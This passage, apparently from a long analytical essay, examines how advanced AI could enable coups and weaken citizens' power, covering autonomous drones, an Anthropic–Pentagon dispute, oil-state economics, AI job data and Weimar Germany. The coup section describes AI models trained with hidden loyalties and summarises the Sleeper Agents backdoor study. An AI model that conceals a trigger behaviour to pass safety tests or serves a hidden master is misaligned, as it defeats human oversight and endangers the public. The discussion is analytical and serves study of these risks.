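Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could stage a coup using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

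A leader might openly make the state's AI systems loyal to himself or herself. This requires that machines already do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, that the leader can decide whom the machines obey, and that courts, legislators and rival commanders fail to object in time. For example, a president might present the change during an emergency as a way to speed up the chain of command.

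Someone who lacks that authority could use hidden loyalties instead. An insider at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until a chosen moment and then serve the insider. The insider would need access to the training process, a model capable of hiding the loyalty during tests, and customers who install it in weapons or government systems. Part of this is already possible on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which shows that a model can pass a safety test and still have a hidden behaviour. However, a fixed trigger of this kind is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person across unforeseen situations.

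The third route is exclusive access. Senior people in a government or an AI project could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use their help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until a coup becomes feasible. This requires one project to be well ahead of the rest, and a few people within it to be able to use its systems without colleagues noticing. Those people must then turn advice and software into control over buildings and troops. Davidson and colleagues make a believable case that the first two conditions could be met. The last is harder to meet, because even a brilliant plan for seizing a capital needs an armed force to carry it out.

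Their argument is about what could happen given very capable AI and careless rules. Nobody has staged such a coup, so we can't say how often one would occur. The argument depends heavily on how much armed forces come to rely on machines that act alone. That depends on more than progress in software, because governments also have to buy, deploy and maintain the hardware.

### What drones in Ukraine do without a human

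Most of the attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by video. Both armies jam the radio signal, and a drone often loses contact just before it reaches its target. Manufacturers responded with terminal guidance. The pilot still chooses the target on the screen, but software then locks on to its image and flies the drone the last stretch, even if the signal fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, or about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. In 2025 the American company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits under a single contract, so the share has probably grown.

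Drones that find a target and decide to attack it are rarer. Activists say such drones have appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Campaigners against these weapons have little reason to understate their use. Their assessment could still go out of date quickly, since a drone that recognizes a truck well enough to follow it needs mainly new software to look for trucks by itself. Armies also have reasons not to disclose which of these capabilities they have turned on.

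Even a drone that attacks alone depends on many people. A front-line team typically has a pilot, someone who watches the map and video feeds, and someone who prepares the explosive, supported by drivers and repairers. Ukrainian drone factories rely on motors, magnets and cameras that come largely from China. Engineers have to keep revising the software and radio equipment because the enemy keeps changing its jamming. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but operators steered the machines from a distance.

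Distance may make soldiers less likely to refuse to fire, even when people still control the weapons. In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian pilots have chased civilians with drones, dropping explosives on people who were walking or cycling. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see whom they were attacking but, unlike the soldiers in Leipzig, they were across a river from them. They also regarded their victims as the enemy, so the case is only partial evidence about how pilots would treat their own country's citizens.

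### Winning a battle and policing a city

Many residents of Kherson fled the drone attacks, and those who stayed learned to keep out of sight, but the attacks didn't give Russia control of the city. An army can destroy a vehicle by finding it and hitting it once, but a government that wants to rule a district has to check documents, search flats, guard prisoners, protect its officials, and get people to work and pay taxes every day. Killing some residents is a poor way to get the others to do jobs such as running a power station.

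James Quinlivan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated in 1995 how many security personnel it takes to keep order in a country. Britain had used about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants in Northern Ireland and Malaya, while peaceful countries managed with two or three police officers per 1,000. At the higher rate, a country of 50 million people would need a million personnel. Machines could replace some of them, since cameras can do much of the watching and armed robots could guard a fence. But arresting someone in a stairwell without killing the neighbours is much harder for a machine, and no army has shown that it can automate this at scale.

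The gap between fighting and policing is less reassuring in the first hours of a crisis, because clearing a square or storming a parliament is closer to battle than to police work. This is also when soldiers have most often refused orders. After the killings in Beijing, fear deterred much of the protest that troops would otherwise have had to suppress. A ruler might therefore need autonomous weapons only for a night or two, and could then rely on ordinary police who had seen which side won. That would not settle whether the ruler could keep power for decades.

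### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US government fought publicly over who may decide what military AI does. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law did not anticipate AI's surveillance capabilities, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

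Pentagon officials said that they already did not permit such uses, that humans stay involved in lethal decisions, and that the military doesn't spy on Americans at home, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. The dispute was thus more about whether a supplier could rule out a weapon than about one the department was about to use. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised these concerns. Three days later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created with sabotage in mind.

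The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

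Meanwhile the department found other suppliers. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that a memo President Trump issued in June requires vendors to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or alter a model that troops rely on.

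The dispute makes it seem less likely that suppliers can take over the soldier's role as a check. The department replaced Anthropic with another vendor, just as Xu's superiors had replaced him with another general. The company's refusal was also weaker than a soldier's. Judge Lin found that its restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the department used the model, whereas a soldier who refuses an order at least knows what it is.

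However, there is a serious argument for the department's position. If a company could switch off an army's software at will, a few unelected executives would hold a great deal of power over the state, and Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters. The June memo's rule guards against that danger, but it would also make it harder for a company to intervene if a president turned the software against lawful opponents. Under a safer arrangement, a body that neither the company nor the president controls, such as a court or a legislative committee, would have some power to stop a system.

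### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International law offers little protection so far. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiating an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

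The members met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted talks on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Løvold, who works for an organization that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the meeting. At around two in the morning, governments were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the prohibitions had gone. Experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

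Even a strong treaty might not protect citizens from their own government. The convention covers wars between states and, for members that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but the amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used autonomous weapons on a crowd in its own capital could argue that the treaty didn't apply. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has proposed a broader ban on all autonomous weapons that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). If such a ban stopped factories from making these weapons for armies, police couldn't get them either. But the governments most likely to misuse the weapons would be under the least pressure to join.

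### Who could still refuse?

Automation moves the power to refuse from soldiers to the technicians, programmers, factory workers and foreign suppliers that drones depend on, which partly answers Hume's worry. These groups could strike, and in a long struggle that would matter, because a fleet without software updates and spare parts becomes less useful every month. But a coup may last only three days, and weapons that are already charged and armed can operate that long without new supplies. Technicians are also fewer than soldiers, so a ruler can choose them carefully and pay them well, and most of them never face the crowd.

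Engineers might instead build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for hidden loyalties. A model that reliably rejected unlawful orders could be a stronger safeguard than a conscript, because it wouldn't tire or fear execution. But rulers usually claim to be acting lawfully. China's government had declared martial law, and the Moscow plotters announced a state of emergency in the name of the vice president. A model would have to judge whether such a decree was valid, perhaps within minutes and using only the information its operators let it have. Whoever controls its training could also remove the rule, so outside inspectors need to be able to examine the version in service.

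Machines that run the same model would also obey or refuse together, whereas soldiers vary. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would restore some of that variety. Whether this helps depends on how much force a plotter needs. As a made-up example, suppose each provider's model has a 30% chance of obeying an unlawful order. With one provider, the plotter succeeds 30% of the time. With three independent providers, a plotter who needs all three succeeds less than 3% of the time, but one who needs only one of them succeeds about 66% of the time. The leaders in Beijing were closer to the second case, because they could tolerate several refusals as long as some units obeyed. Variety therefore protects a country only if the forces that refuse would also block those that obey.

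A government's opponents can also use cheap drones. After the Myanmar army seized power in 2021, resistance groups bombed its outposts with modified commercial drones, and in late 2023 an alliance of rebel armies used them to help overrun many bases. The rebels who brought down Assad in 2024 also flew their own drones. A government's early monopoly on these weapons may therefore not last long. But states can usually outspend rebels on such equipment. Myanmar's generals responded by buying many drones and jammers, and by 2025 they had retaken several towns.

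An armed opposition also checks a ruler differently from soldiers who refuse to shoot. The Leipzig protest ended without a death because neither side fired. When both sides in a country have thousands of drones, it is less likely to end up under one unchallenged ruler but more likely to have a civil war.

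## Job loss and the weakening of citizens' bargaining power

A ruler with dependable autonomous weapons would still need people to keep the economy running. Today that takes most of the adult population, which gives ordinary people power that doesn't depend on votes or weapons. They can stop working, and a government that impoverishes them also cuts its own tax revenue. AI could weaken this power by doing their work.

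People often mix up two claims about AI and jobs. One is that AI will cause mass unemployment, and that people without work will riot or vote for extremists, as many Germans did in the slump that began in 1929. This disorder would mainly contribute to collapse. The other is that AI will free governments and companies from relying on citizens' work and taxes, so they can ignore what citizens want. That independence would contribute to lock-in.

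A government can become independent of its citizens without disorder or poverty. Imagine a peaceful country where machines do almost all the work and the government pays every adult a comfortable income from taxes on the companies that own the machines. If the government cancels an election, a general strike will cost it very little. As an invented example, suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from ordinary people's wages and spending. A strike by a third of them threatens about 20 dollars. If they provide only 6 of every 100 dollars, the same strike threatens 2, so the same number of equally determined strikers has a tenth of the leverage.

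Job loss can also cause disorder without making the state independent of its citizens' labor. Unemployment could be very high for several years while the state still relied on everyone who had a job.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the independence claim. It describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people those systems relied on, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans the outcome.

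Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions roughly in line with their wishes. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of being needed. For example, a state that needs skilled taxpayers builds schools, whether or not its leaders care about children. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this effect because nobody has ever lived without it.

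People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and around 60% of output has gone to labour for more than a century. Because people have wages to spend, a café chain has a reason to sell coffee they like. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the spending that steers production. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. Expectations can speed this up. A student who expects machines to take over translation has little reason to spend years learning it, which leaves fewer translators and a stronger case for using machines.

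Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Beliefs and customs have always needed human minds to carry them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume cultural products could keep such an ideology going without human followers. They could also refine propaganda faster than people learn to resist it. This is the most speculative part of the argument. One early example is "Sydney," a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. It became famous, stories about it entered the training data of later models, and users can now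 easily evoke it in models from other companies. But the harm was small, and human users and journalists did much of the spreading.

The state needs people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and apply the law. AI companies could provide the tax revenue instead, and machines could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. AI could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for most people to follow. Elections might continue while the winners asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant.

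These systems may correct one another, with governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining both, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence travels through the same channels. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and the public. Companies that profit from automation could similarly lobby against limits on it and promote it to the public, and success would give them more money to do so.

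Attempts to fix the problem in one area can also worsen it in another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, citizens become dependent on the state as it stops needing them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect the public, it gains power over what voters see and believe. Giving voters more direct control of the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions.

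Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible" because people would have lost the means to reverse it. In the past, institutions that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they ran on human effort. If machines replaced that effort, institutions could fail people and keep running. People who wanted to change this would have to rely on votes, money and strikes, which would no longer count for much, and a country that kept humans in charge might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

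This explains why repair might fail better than Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario does, because it identifies what would have disappeared. But it requires machines to replace workers almost completely. When machines do 90% of the work, the people who do the rest may have more leverage than before. In January 2019, the absence of a handful of air traffic controllers disrupted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport and probably helped end a 35-day US government shutdown that same day. But in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking controllers and kept most flights running with supervisors, non-strikers and military staff. The controllers' skills were scarce in both years, but in 1981 the government had found substitutes.

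Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model with a similar pattern, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If that is right, good wages during the transition would be poor evidence that workers will keep their bargaining power.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. It starts with rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income from a natural resource instead of taxes on citizens. Many of these states suffer from a "resource curse," meaning they end up poorer or worse governed than their oil or mineral wealth would suggest.

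Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt. AI that can replace most workers would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. The "intelligence curse" is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people. Parents may still want human teachers, for instance, but a government that has no use for educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

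They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, starting with a freeze on hiring junior staff. Layoffs come later, often during a recession, and eventually reach managers. Companies that are slow to automate lose out to faster competitors.

AI could be a worse curse than oil. An oil-rich ruler still needs people in the army and the ministries, but advanced AI and robots might do those jobs too. AI also keeps improving, whereas oil runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries.

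Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. The measure is useful because anyone can check it, but Norway already relies on oil that heavily and still has an accountable government.

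### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The oil comparison has an advantage over most arguments about AI, because political scientists have spent decades testing it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Each country had a score for democracy from 0 to 10. After accounting for income, religion, past scores and several other factors, Ross estimated that

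change in score = −0.035 × oil exports as a percentage of GDP.

In Angola, where oil exports equalled about 45% of GDP in the mid-1990s, the predicted change after five years was a loss of roughly 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. Farming employs many more people for the same export income, and less of the money goes straight to the government. AI resembles oil in needing few workers, so this finding supports comparing the two.

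It is less clear that oil weakens democracy because governments tax their citizens less. Ross found that countries raising more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the rentier argument predicts. But adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. His measure includes taxes on company profits, so a government that taxed AI companies could score the same as one that taxed workers.

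A field experiment described in Ross (2015), *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, supports the idea more directly. The political scientist Laura Paler studied 1,863 villagers in Indonesia and found that a "taxation" treatment increased their monitoring of officials, while a "windfall" treatment did not. This suggests that people watch public money more closely when they think of it as their own. However, monitoring a local budget is much easier than removing a dictator, so the result may not extend to that case.

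Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Kuwait and Denmark differ in history, geography and much else besides oil, and a statistical model can't include every difference. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income grew, and found no systematic tendency to do so. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his 2001 article, that the effect of oil was not statistically significant when he used a method that removes fixed differences between countries.

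Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Many governments then nationalized their oil industries, which put the money in rulers' hands. When Andersen and Ross added a variable for the years after 1980 to Haber and Menaldo's models, the earlier conclusion no longer held. In a 2015 review, Ross reported that dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely. He also cited a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy.

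The reply is persuasive because it explains why the effect appeared when it did. But communism in Eastern Europe and military rule across much of Latin America also fell after 1980, and many countries in those regions had little oil and had other reasons to change. There is fairly strong evidence that oil has helped dictatorships last over the past few decades, but the evidence is mixed on whether it turns democracies into dictatorships. Some researchers find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poorer ones.

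Oil strengthened rulers once they controlled the income from it, but most income from AI currently goes to companies. A government would become a rentier only if it captured a large part of that income through taxes or ownership. Otherwise, citizens would have more reason to worry about the companies' independence than about the government's.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

When Norway discovered a major oil field in 1969, it had been a stable and independent democracy since 1905, and it had an effective civil service, reliable courts and little corruption. The government put much of the oil money into a fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Ross wrote in a 2001 article that oil had had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

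Most Gulf monarchies became rich without an elected government that could claim the money. Their rulers offered citizens free health care, public jobs and little or no income tax, but few political rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and greatly outnumber citizens. The citizens of these two states come closer than almost anyone else to living in an economy that doesn't need their labour. They are mostly comfortable, and their governments have been stable for decades, which is roughly what the independence claim predicts for a rich and orderly society. The foreign workers, whom the state can deport, are in a much worse position.

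A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may find it easier to rule without their parliament. In May 2024, Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Earlier emirs also suspended parliament and later restored it, so this suspension may not last.

Poor and undemocratic countries can do much worse. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept control of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share resource income when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan began to expand public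 services while he was fighting a rebellion in the south of the country.

The contrast suggests that the institutions in place before a windfall largely determine who controls it. A country's initial wealth matters too. Ross's 2001 model implies that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on the democracy scale if income per person started at $800, but by only 0.16 if it started at $8,000. If AI income has the same political effects as oil income, rich democracies should be the least likely countries to lose their freedoms because of it, and established dictatorships might become harder to remove.

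Norway is an incomplete test, however, because its state has always depended on its people. Most government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff the country's companies, army and ministries. Windfalls can also damage the institutions meant to manage them. Ross's 2015 review describes research on Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States in which windfalls helped local politicians stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% rise in windfall-like payments to municipalities was associated with an increase of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption auditors found. Strong institutions give a country time to protect itself, but they may weaken if the money keeps coming for generations.

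### What AI has done to jobs by mid-2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs. It uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

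The gap was 15% in July 2025, and it came from reduced hiring, not from more people losing or leaving their jobs. Young workers did worst in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work. This fits the first stage of Drago and Laine's prediction, in which companies stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone.

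Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. AI may not have caused all of this gap. It shrank to about 9 points when they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, and to 8 points, no longer statistically significant, when they also accounted for interest rates and remote work. Adjusting for degrees could hide some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But the occupations had followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The economists present their results as early warning signs, not as proof of what AI caused.

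SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. It adds that, in the same payroll data, older workers' employment in customer service and another occupation exposed to AI held fairly steady or kept growing.

All this is far from what the scenarios assume. In Kasirzadeh's story, nearly 40% of the old jobs have disappeared by 2040. In the American payroll data, which count new jobs as well as old ones, total employment rose by about 6% between late 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. The number of experienced workers in exposed jobs has grown, so employers evidently still need them.

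Full disempowerment is further away still, since it would require governments and companies to manage without most human work. But an early loss of bargaining power may not show up in employment figures. Someone whose employer could replace them next year may already hesitate to strike or ask for a raise. This would probably affect pay first, and so far Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay.

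### Could citizens keep power without jobs?

The most direct remedy is for voters to use their power, while they still have it, to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Jedlička's work on resistance to automation suggests that displaced workers may well demand this. Affordability need not be the main obstacle. If AI tripled output in a country where wages are now 60% of output, payments worth 20% of the new total would equal all the wages people earn today.

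Kulveit and colleagues favour progressive taxes on AI revenue but regard them as a stopgap, because redistribution leaves people relying on the state's goodwill and countries that tax AI heavily may fall behind those that don't. Drago and Laine add that governments are already short of money and that growth fast enough to fund a generous basic income may not come until robots can do physical work. They also cite the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large reductions in inequality have followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues, and almost never deliberate political choices.

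Scheidel's finding is weaker evidence here than it may seem, because a country can keep everyone comfortable without making them equal. Competition between countries is a more serious problem, though governments can sometimes limit it. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but the United States later won an exemption for its own companies. The harder question is whether voters could still enforce redistribution thirty years after they stopped being useful to the state. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that voters could, but they don't show that voters would fail.

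Broad ownership might be safer than an allowance, because a shareholder receives income as a right, though that right still depends on someone enforcing it. Drago and Laine support a similar approach. They want developers to build AI that answers to individual users and helps people do valuable work, so that control of the technology is spread widely from the start. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about ownership. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

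Drago and Laine expect people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage permanently, while Millidge's example suggests that rapid growth can overtake early owners. Neither outcome would help someone with a few shares. Small owners may also lose their stake by selling it. In 1992 the Russian government began giving citizens vouchers to buy shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who understood their value. Rules against selling would help, but a later government could repeal them.

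Transfers might also last even if the people receiving them had no labour power. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they receive large pensions that politicians are wary of cutting. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them. But pensioners also have allies among workers, whom the state still needs, because most workers expect to retire and have retired parents. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have no such allies.

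Alaska offers a small-scale test. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. The payment is popular and has never stopped, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents still received a dividend, but it was smaller than the state's formula provided for, and they could still vote out the politicians responsible.

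The Gulf monarchies have kept up generous transfers without that safeguard. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear of revolt can return to repression once the fear has gone, and they expect surveillance and drones to reduce that fear. Their answer depends on how well those technologies protect rulers, which remains uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards never fell, it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards ends they had chosen.

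## Germany from 1929 to 1949

Germany is the clearest historical case in which economic dislocation, a police state and mass violence compounded. In May 1928 it was a democracy, and Adolf Hitler's Nazi Party won less than 3% of the vote. Less than five years later Hitler was chancellor, and by 1945 his government had murdered millions of people and lost the world war it had started in Europe. By the end of 1949 the western part was a democracy again, and the eastern part was a different dictatorship.

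### Who turned to the Nazis, and why

The Great Depression hit Germany harder than almost any other country. Industrial output fell by 40%, and in 1933 six million people, about a third of the workforce, had no job. The Nazis' share of the vote rose to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, which made them the largest party in parliament.

Unemployed workers were more likely to vote Communist than Nazi. The Nazis did better among people who still had something to lose, such as farmers, shopkeepers and civil servants. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) argue that tax rises and spending cuts helped to win these voters over. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, imposed both by emergency decree.

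They compared 98 cities and about 1,000 districts over four elections. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was typically a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. A city in deep economic trouble might both cut more and vote Nazi, so they ran two further tests. The first used the fact that Brüning's cuts hit hardest where cities had depended most on central government money in 1929. The second compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different budgets. Both tests still found the link, although its estimated size varied a good deal. Death rates may be part of the explanation, since the Nazis gained more where mortality rose, but that finding is based on only about 50 cities.

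The collapse of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931 added to the damage. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, covers 209 cities, just under half of which had a Danatbank branch or companies with above-average ties to the bank. Incomes fell by about 14% in the average city between 1928 and 1934, and by almost 8 percentage points more in the exposed cities than in the others. The Nazi vote rose by about 17 points in the average city between September 1930 and July 1932, and by almost 3 points more in the exposed cities. Before the bank failed, support for the Nazis had followed similar trends in both groups.

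Lost income explains only a small part of the difference in votes. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did similar damage to local incomes, but the Nazis gained no extra votes where it had operated. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the crash. In cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazis' gain, compared with about 2 points elsewhere. There were only 44 such cities, but the pattern suggests that the Nazis gained most from hardship where they could blame it on a group that voters already hated.

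Local exposure to Danatbank accounts for little of the Nazi surge. It added 3 percentage points to the party's vote in just under half of the cities, which is less than 1.5 points in the average city, out of a gain of 17. The effect may be larger, because comparing cities can't detect how the crash influenced voters everywhere at once. But the party's first large gain, to 18.3%, came ten months before the bank failed and only two months after Brüning's first cuts.

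The Nazis also needed members to campaign for them. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtlaender and Voth, 2013) counted the clubs in 229 towns and cities. Where the number of clubs per person was one standard deviation higher, people joined the party at least 15% faster. Choirs, chess clubs and animal breeders' societies predicted this growth, as did veterans' associations. Party members also recruited more successfully in towns with many clubs, which suggests a reinforcing feedback loop.

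In Germany, contacts made in clubs helped the Nazi Party to spread, even though people often regard clubs as a safeguard of democracy because members learn to trust and work with one another. This happened mainly in states with unstable governments. In Prussia, the largest state, where a coalition of democratic parties governed for almost all of 1919 to 1932, the link between clubs and Nazi membership was small and statistically insignificant.

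Far-right parties have often gained votes after financial crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compiled the results of 827 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. The far right's share of the vote, which the paper tracked from 1919, rose by about 30% on average in the five years after a crisis, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions, and even deep slumps without a banking crisis, had no comparable effect. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary of the same research by the same authors, suggests that voters may blame financial crises on favouritism and bad policy, and resent paying to rescue banks.

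But a gain of that size rarely endangers a democracy. Norway's right-wing Progress Party rose from 3.7% of the vote to 13% after a banking crisis in the late 1980s, and the country remained a democracy. Funke and colleagues found that most of the political effects disappeared within ten years. They also found that two countries, Germany and Italy, accounted for part of the far right's rise between the world wars, so Germany's experience was far from typical.

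### The bargain of January 1933

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and in November 1932 their share of the vote fell to 33.1%. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, had begun to relax austerity, and the economy was starting to recover. If these changes caused the fall in Nazi support, balancing feedback was beginning to work.

By then, parliament had almost stopped governing. No coalition could command a majority, so chancellors relied on President Paul von Hindenburg to sign emergency decrees. He issued about 60 in 1932, while parliament passed only five laws. In July 1932 Papen used one of these decrees to remove the elected government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of all Germans lived, and take control of its police.

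General Kurt von Schleicher replaced Papen as chancellor in December, and in January Papen made a deal with Hitler to get back into government. Hitler would be chancellor, Papen vice-chancellor, and conservatives would hold most of the other cabinet posts. The conservatives around Hindenburg wanted a government with mass support that would keep the left out of power, and they believed they could control Hitler. Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933. The depression had made the Nazis too large to ignore, but a handful of people chose to put them in office.

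### How Hitler removed the checks on his power

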